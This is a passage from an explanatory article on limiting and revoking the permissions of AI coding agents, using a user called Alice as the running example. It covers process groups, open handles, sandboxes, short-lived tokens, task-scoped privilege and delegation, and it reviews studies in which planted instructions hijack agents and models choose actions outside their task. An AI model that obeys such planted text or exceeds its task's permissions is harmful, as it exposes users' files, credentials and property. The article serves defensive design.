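For example, if the sources found 100 and 80 certificates and had 40 in common, the estimate would be 200. The researchers applied this method to data from the security company Symantec and VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. They estimated that at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates were being used to sign malware, depending on the week. The two sources together had found just over a third of them. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

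Even a prompt revocation with the right date could fail to reach the user. Like macOS, the Windows versions of the time ran a program if they couldn't check whether its certificate had been revoked. In the study, 788 certificates didn't include any address where Windows could check. For another 19, the authority's list showed the certificate as revoked while its online service reported it as valid, and Windows accepted the online service's answer. These measurements are nine years old, and both Windows and the authorities may have improved.

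Attigah and Igbe published newer figures for Macs in November 2026, based on 857 revoked certificates associated with malware. Apple had revoked half of them within about a day of issuing them, but the mean was 161 days and a tenth lasted at least 576 days. These figures aren't comparable with the Windows delay because they count from the day Apple issued the certificate, which may be long before anyone used it for malware. They also need some caution because Attigah and Igbe report only 816 malicious files with revoked certificates, fewer than the 857 certificates.

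In one of their cases, a certificate stayed valid for 9.7 years after malware signed with it appeared on VirusTotal. In another, Apple revoked the certificate a week before any antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged the signed file, so Apple evidently doesn't rely only on those programs.

### Ending the agent and everything it started

Certificate checks mostly happen when a program starts. If Alice's agent is already running, she needs to end its processes herself.

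Ending the harness doesn't necessarily end the programs it started. On Linux, when a parent process ends, the kernel gives its children a new parent, often the first process started at boot. A test program the agent left in the background can therefore keep running, and it becomes harder to trace because its chain of parent processes no longer leads back to the agent.

Pressing Ctrl+C reaches more programs, since the terminal sends an interrupt signal to every process in the foreground job. But it misses background jobs and programs that have started their own session. A program can also ignore this signal, or the request to exit that `kill` sends by default, but it can't ignore `SIGKILL`.

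A more reliable method is to put the agent in a group before it starts. On Linux this is a *control group*. A process started by a member of the group joins it automatically, and the kernel can kill the whole group at once. Windows job objects are similar. Giving the agent a separate account also helps, because an administrator can end everything that runs as the agent's user 1001 without closing Alice's editor and browser, which run as user 1000.

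Disabling the agent's account prevents new logins but doesn't stop processes that are already running, which keep the user ID they started with. Some work may also be outside both the group and the account, such as a job the agent asked a build server to run or a command it scheduled for the next morning. Alice would need to cancel each of these separately.

### Files that are already open

When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the permissions and gives the process a *handle* for later reads and writes. The kernel normally doesn't recheck the file's permission list each time the process uses the handle. If Alice removes `alice-agent` from the list while the agent has the file open, the agent can't open the file again, but it can keep using the handle it already has. Windows works much the same way, because it records the allowed kinds of access in the handle.

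A handle can outlast the process that opened it. On Linux, a child process can inherit its parent's handles, so the background test program may hold one that the harness opened. Deleting the file doesn't revoke access either, because the kernel keeps the contents until the last process closes its handle. SELinux can block an open handle, since it rechecks reads and writes after an administrator changes its policy or the file's label. Some capability systems can revoke the handle itself.

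If Alice removes the agent's access only to the repository's top folder, a process already working in a subfolder may still be able to open files there, because Linux resolves a relative path from the process's current folder and doesn't check the folders above it. She has to change the permissions on the subfolders too. The agent's account also owns any files it created, so the agent can change their permissions back.

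It is therefore safer to end the agent's processes before changing its permissions, since the kernel closes a process's handles when the process ends. Neither step takes back what the agent has already read. If the agent opened Alice's private key, she has to assume a copy exists and replace the key on every server that accepts it.

### Rules that need a new sandbox

According to NVIDIA, Alice can change OpenShell's network rules and credentials while the sandbox is running, but she needs a new sandbox to change the rules for files and processes.

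The file rules are fixed because of Landlock, the Linux feature that enforces them. A process applies Landlock restrictions to itself before it starts the agent, and the agent and all its children inherit them. They can add restrictions but can't remove any, which protects Alice from an agent that tries to give itself more access. But Alice can't tighten the rules from outside. If she realises halfway through a task that the sandbox can read the second client's code, she has to destroy the sandbox and start a new one with a shorter list of folders.

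That interrupts the task, but it is also thorough. Destroying the sandbox ends the agent and its children together and closes their handles.

Credentials are easier to withdraw. Alice can detach one from the sandbox, which makes the agent's placeholder for it useless. She can also remove a network destination while the agent works. OpenShell checks a program when that program opens a connection, so a connection that is already open might outlast the change, as an open file does.

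### Credentials that expire by themselves

Once a credential has left the laptop, Alice depends on other companies' servers to reject it. 1Password's proposed design relies mainly on credentials expiring quickly. Culea estimates that a stolen access token would be useful for about fifteen minutes, and a stolen token for a single action for about one minute. The design doesn't give local agents *refresh tokens*, which apps normally use to get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again.

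When Alice stops the agent, the authorization server immediately stops issuing it tokens. In the full design, the server also sends a revocation signal to the outside services, which should act on it almost in real time. Culea concedes that some delay will remain between Alice pressing "stop" and every service acting on the signal. The tokens still expire if the signal never arrives.

Expiry therefore has the opposite weakness from certificate revocation. A laptop keeps trusting a revoked certificate until it receives notice of the revocation, but a service stops accepting a token within minutes without any notice. The agent has to keep obtaining new tokens, so even an honest agent stops working if the authorization server is unavailable.

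A token's short lifetime gives little protection if the attacker is already present when the token is created. In the TanStack attack, according to The Hacker News, malicious code in a cache made the project's own build system steal a publishing token the moment it was created, so the attacker didn't need a maintainer's password.

### Alice presses "stop"

Suppose the agent runs under its own account, and all of 1Password's design is in place except the revocation signals. The agent has started a background test program that is writing to a log file in the repository. At 14:57 the authorization server issued a fifteen-minute access token, and at 14:59:30 it issued a one-minute token for opening a pull request. Alice then presses a "stop" button that ends only the harness and tells the authorization server to issue no more tokens.

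| Time | What changes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The harness ends, and the server refuses new tokens | The test program runs on, and a program with copies of both tokens could open the pull request |
| 15:00:10 | Alice removes the agent's account from the permissions of the repository and its subfolders | The test program can't open another file there, but it can still write to the log |
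| 15:00:30 | The one-minute token expires | The code-hosting service rejects new actions, but a service that checks only the access token would accept them |
| 15:01:00 | Alice ends every process under the agent's account, which closes the log | Scheduled jobs and outside services can continue work they have already accepted |
| 15:12:00 | The access token expires | Any pull request remains open until somebody closes it |

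A better button would end the whole process group at 15:00:00, so the test program would lose its handle a minute earlier. Revocation signals could shorten the twelve minutes to seconds at services that support them. But if Alice had given the agent an ordinary long-lived token from the code-hosting service, a stolen copy could keep working until she deleted the token there.

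## Can an agent be held to what its task needs?

Alice would have less authority to take back if the agent had only the permissions its current task needed. Permissions tied to the binary can't be limited this way, because the binary stays the same from one task to the next. She might ask the agent to draft a letter to a client, which needs one document and a connection to the model's provider, and later to deploy the client's website, which needs access to the production server. If the binary's permissions cover both tasks, the agent can also reach the production server while it drafts the letter.

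Two running copies of an agent have the same hash and signature, so permissions tied to the binary are the same for both. If one copy works in one client's repository and the other in a second client's, the binary's permissions must include both repositories, and an instruction planted in one can make the copy working there read the other. Giving the agent a separate account doesn't help, because, as *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out, that is not the same as giving each running copy its own permissions.

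Giving each copy of an agent a number, as 1Password's proposed names do, would tell the copies apart. But copies don't match tasks one-to-one. Alice may use one copy for both the letter and the deployment without restarting it, and one repair may involve several sub-agents. The system therefore has to record the task as well, and end the task's permissions when it finishes.

### Three limits at once

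An agent's effective authority E can be written as an overlap of three sets:

E = U ∩ B ∩ T

U is the set of operations the user may perform, B the set the binary may perform, and T the set the task needs. Each operation acts on a specific resource, such as reading a particular file. E contains only the operations in all three sets. U prevents the agent from having more authority than Alice. B sets the limits that apply to every task, such as never opening the private key.

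The numbers below are invented counts of the files Alice's agent might read and the network destinations it might contact while it repairs the test.

| Resource | Number | In U? | In B? | In T? | In E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the first client's repository | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build tools and libraries | 15,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files in the second client's repository | 3,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
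| A colleague's private test data | 500 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice's keys, browser profile and personal files | 30,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model provider, code host and package index | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment servers and company tools | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A server with sample data for the test | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Other sites that her employer's firewall allows | 387 | Yes | No | No | No |

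Alice can read 50,000 of these files, the binary's rules allow 20,500, and the task's rules allow 17,500. The agent can read 17,000. Alice can contact 400 destinations, the binary's rules allow 12, and the task's rules allow 4. The agent can contact 3.

The task limit removes only 3,000 files that the other two limits would have allowed, but those files are the second client's code. The overlap between the three limits can also be too small for the task. The test needs the sample-data server, which the binary's rules leave out, so the repair may fail until somebody changes those rules.

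T also depends on how the agent does the job. It might repair the test with the library Alice already has, or download a newer version, which requires access to the package index. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that least privilege should begin with this choice. If A(π) is the set of permissions a plan π requires, and G is the set the agent already has, the agent should first look for an adequate plan with A(π) ⊆ G. It should request more permissions only if it finds none. A system that only trims permissions to fit the agent's first plan won't find a less intrusive plan that would have worked.

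### What a hijacked agent can still do

Suppose an attacker uses a paragraph in a library's documentation to take control of the agent during the repair. The agent can't open Alice's private key, read the second client's code or contact the outsider's server. It can still install a malicious package and, if it can write to the repository, delete the code or hide a security flaw in it. Unless a further rule restricts its requests, it can also push the repository to an outsider's account at the code host. These attacks might use the same permissions as a legitimate repair.

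*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much a task limit can stop. It used 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, each with a planted instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the action a model chose after reading the instruction, then submitted that same action with different credentials, so any difference in the outcome came from the credential. One credential was valid for any action, while the others covered only the actions and resources on the task's list.

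Five small, locally run models made about 6,400 decisions and chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With the broad credential, 1,649 of these actions succeeded, and the rate of harmful actions ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% depending on the model. With the narrower credentials, none succeeded, and the service never refused an action that the task allowed. A request took about two milliseconds with either the broad credential or the simplest narrow one. After a refusal, some models nearly always continued safely, but one did so only 54% of the time.

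Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it was outside the task's list of allowed actions and the service carried it out, so a service that enforced the list correctly had to score zero. A harmful action on the list, such as sabotaging the file that the user asked the agent to edit, wouldn't count. The experiment shows that these models often went outside their tasks and that the enforcement worked. It doesn't test whether anyone can write a good list, because Hagverdiyev supplied the lists.

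### When one agent calls another

Attahri's delegation record identifies the actor that performs an action, the delegator that gave the actor authority to perform it, the limits on what the actor may do (scope), who approved the action (confirmation), and where the request came from (provenance).

Suppose Alice's coding agent finds that the test needs a newer library. It calls a package agent, which downloads the library and calls a scanner to check the file for malware. The three records might look like this.

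| Part | Coding agent | Package agent | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Coding agent, copy 42 | Package agent, copy 7 | Scanner, copy 3 |
| Delegator | Alice | Coding agent, copy 42 | Package agent, copy 7 |
| Scope | Edit the repository, run tests and download packages until 17:00 | Download one named library until 15:30 | Read the downloaded file until 15:10 |
| Confirmation | Alice approved the task at 14:45 | Covered by Alice's approval | Covered by Alice's approval |
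| Provenance | Alice's typed request | The coding agent's call, linked to Alice's request | The package agent's call, linked to both earlier records |

The scope narrows at each step. If the coding agent has authority E₁, the package agent should have

E₂ = E₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ T₂

where B₂ is what the package agent's binary may do and T₂ is what its part of the task needs. Its binary may also have permission to publish packages, because other users need that. But the coding agent can't publish, so the package agent can't publish on its behalf.

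An agent that acts on another agent's request can become a confused deputy unless its authority is limited to what the requesting agent could do. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* with a web-search agent whose hidden instructions told it to ask for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it broadcast the request to the other agents, and the agent that controlled the lock opened the door. With the limit in place, the door would have stayed locked.

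A record like this helps only if each service enforces the limit in it, and a service may not be able to express that limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent email anyone. Alice's one-branch limit could be lost in the same way.

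Narrowing each agent's scope doesn't limit the total either. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each buys one item, as its limit allows, so together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. Retries can also cause duplicate purchases, because a purchase that seems to have timed out may have gone through. Ordinary software can repeat the request under the same identifier so that the shop recognises the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan and send a different request, which the shop would treat as a new order.

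### Handing out tokens

Capability systems, which Hardy came to prefer, build this narrowing into the tokens that programs hold.

Miller and colleagues explain why capability systems suit programs that start and stop often. Someone has to keep a file's permission list up to date, which is manageable for a few user accounts, but an agent might start a new sub-agent every few seconds. In a capability system, a process can start another and give it some of its own tokens without anyone editing a list.

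When Alice starts her agent, her shell could give it a token for reading and writing the repository. The agent could start the test program with a weaker token that permits only reading. Neither program could open the private key, even if it knew the file's name, because neither would have a token for that file. The agent could send a token only to a program that it already had a token to contact, so Alice could confine a group of programs by giving them no connection to programs outside the group.

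She can also keep the ability to withdraw access by giving the agent a token for a *forwarder*, a small component that passes requests on to the repository, instead of a token for the repository itself. When she tells the forwarder to stop, the agent's token and every copy the agent has passed on become useless. This method, which Miller and colleagues trace to 1974, could also cut off a background program that still has a file open.

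Linux already has something similar, since one process can pass an open file handle to another. Miller and colleagues consider these handles nearly equivalent to capabilities. But an agent given only a few handles would still run as user 1000 and could open Alice's other files by name, unless a sandbox prevented it.

Capabilities don't stop a misled model from choosing the wrong token, or from combining two legitimate ones to copy the repository to the wrong place. The system enforces E precisely, but somebody still has to decide which tokens the agent gets.

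### Permission from the user's own action

Alice can make some of that decision through actions she would take anyway. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues designed buttons that an app can place in its window but that the system draws and controls. If the user clicks the camera button, the app gets one photo, without a separate permission prompt. With a file picker, the app likewise receives only the file the user selects.

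The system has to make sure the click is genuine. In this design, a button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't make one suddenly appear where the user is about to click. The app can change the button's appearance only in a few approved ways, and it can't produce a click itself.

Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that only five needed permanent access to data such as text messages or contacts. Some of the others would have needed changes, such as a system-drawn control for scheduling regular access. In a survey of 186 people, most already believed that an app couldn't use the camera until they pressed the camera button.

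Alice could use a system-drawn picker to give her agent the repository, which would determine much of T without her writing a rule. But the design works best when each access follows a click, and she doesn't click before each of the agent's 100 actions. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that access without a click is harder to limit. An agent that operates the screen could also press the buttons itself, unless the system can distinguish its clicks from hers. A malicious app could trick her into clicking, for example by using the buttons as squares in a game of noughts and crosses.

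### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. It gives every tool five labels, which describe what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether the output is trustworthy, and whether the output is private. In their tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of which information has reached which agent and tool. The researchers wrote rules about paths through this graph. One rule blocks a call to a tool that writes or executes if the tool's sensitivity is moderate or high and untrusted outside content appears earlier on the path. Under other rules, SEAgent can ask the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

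On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. The researchers tested ordinary tasks on another benchmark, API-Bank.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged by SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
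| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The rule checks took three to six milliseconds on average. SEAgent's memory component, which was off in these tests, seems to reduce accuracy. In a different version of the benchmark, SEAgent with memory on got 50.0% of two-tool calls right, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues also report good task results with several agents, but they didn't enforce the rules in those runs.

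The rules may suit a coding agent less well. The only two false alarms came when the agent read Wikipedia before a sensitive action. Alice's agent reads outside documentation and then runs shell commands many times a day. If she labels the shell as sensitive, SEAgent will block this normal work. She could label the documentation as trusted, as Ji and colleagues suggest for Wikipedia, but then the rule wouldn't stop an instruction planted there.

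SEAgent also doesn't work out what a task needs. Ji and colleagues define an attack as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request needs, but they concede that this set is often unknown in advance. Their rules instead treat certain flows of information as suspicious in every task. The rules don't adjust access to the task, for example by letting the agent use the production server for a deployment but not for writing a letter.

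### AgenticOS

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Tencent, proposes basing an agent's permissions on its task. Before it starts, each agent submits a manifest that lists the documents it will read, where it will write, which sites and tools it will use, and which actions need a person's approval. The manifest also includes the agent's build hash and signature, which identify the program, but the permissions come from the other entries.

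A component called Weaver then builds an interface that contains only the functions on the list. If the manifest doesn't include network access, the agent has no function for opening a connection. The functions are narrow ones, such as `RunUnitTest`, `ApplyPatch` and `FetchJSON`, and the agent never gets a general function for opening a file or starting a program. Each call carries a token tied to the manifest. The system keeps passwords and keys outside the agent's environment.

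This would fit the letter and the deployment well, because each would have its own manifest. Repairing a test is harder to restrict this way, because a test is a program and the agent can write any code into it before calling `RunUnitTest`. AgenticOS would have to confine the test as tightly as it confines the agent, or the agent could use this function to run anything.

It isn't yet known how well the design works, because the paper describes an architecture and reports no attack rates, task results or timings. Zhao and colleagues expect a call to have more overhead than an ordinary system call, and existing software would need changes to run inside the agent's environment. They accept that no analysis can fully establish whether a program will behave as its manifest declares. Their security argument assumes the manifest comes from a trusted source, so somebody trustworthy has to write or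 approve T.

### Who writes the list?

An instruction such as "Repair the failing test" doesn't name any files, programs or websites. A person, a fixed rule or a model has to list the ones the agent needs, and each is likely to make different mistakes.

| Author | What it might write for Alice's request | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | "Ask me before leaving the repository" | She leaves the decisions until the agent asks |
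| A fixed rule for test repairs | The repository, build tools, code host and package index | It omits the sample-data server and allows downloads that this repair may not need |
| A model | The repository, the sample-data server and pushes to "the project's branches" | It turns one branch into all of them |

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. Many aimed to require little work from the user, define a formally precise policy, or enforce the policy without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three. The five commercial agents they tried tended either to prompt the user often or to let a model review actions with little explanation.

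People don't necessarily write firm rules when they have the chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip, went beyond the user's requests. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those a model had flagged, and a third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

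The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, the group with the model's help blocked 53.9%, and the rule-writers blocked about 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. These results aren't a direct test of Alice, because Yan excluded people who worked in software and the rules covered broad categories instead of one task. Some of the rule-writers also joined later and weren't randomly assigned.

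A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and planted text can't change that answer. A developer could draft the rule from a run recorded in Microsoft's learning mode. But simple rules are poor at identifying what an action does. Yan compared several ways of labelling 120 tools by what they do, such as deleting or sending. Keyword matching gave exactly the same labels as human reviewers for 43.3% of the tools, compared with 16.7% for broad "read", "write" and "admin" categories and 72.5% for a language model. However, the language model gave different action labels on repeated runs for five of ten difficult tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, its labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

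Models make subtler mistakes when they write the policy itself. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written policies into code in a single attempt. For policies that should forbid something, 62.5% of the results were wrong. In a typical error, the model replaced "the assigned nurse" with any nurse. Such code can still be valid, so a syntax check won't catch the mistake. The model also had a written policy to translate, whereas Alice's request doesn't mention permissions.

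Judging one proposed action seems easier than writing the whole list. In a test by Wu and colleagues, SkillScope found 93.1% of the actions that exceeded a user's task, and 93.5% of the actions it flagged were excessive. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven excessive actions and only three of the eleven necessary ones. The people it alerted then approved 46% of the excessive actions. That study did not include planted instructions, which might mislead a reviewing model as well as the agent.

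Developers can also try to train or prompt an agent to use less authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes training that defines how much authority is sufficient for each task and penalises an agent for using more. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to try other tools at the same privilege level before it escalates. Either method might keep an honest agent closer to T, but neither makes the laptop enforce a limit if the agent stops cooperating.

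The list's author also has to decide when to write it. If a model writes T from Alice's request alone, planted text can't influence the list, but the model doesn't yet know about the sample-data server. Even a list written this early may depend on information that arrives later. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. In one test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The plan was correct, but an attacker had added another ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access.

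Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first gets enough access to explore, then looks for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and requests approval for anything more. Alice's agent could begin by reading the repository, with no network access except to the model's provider. It would find the sample-data server's address in a configuration file and ask her to allow connections to it. Zhou and Zhang would let the agent take the address from the file, but the permission would have to come from someone entitled to grant it. Alice would still have to work out whether the address belongs to her client or to whoever last edited the file.
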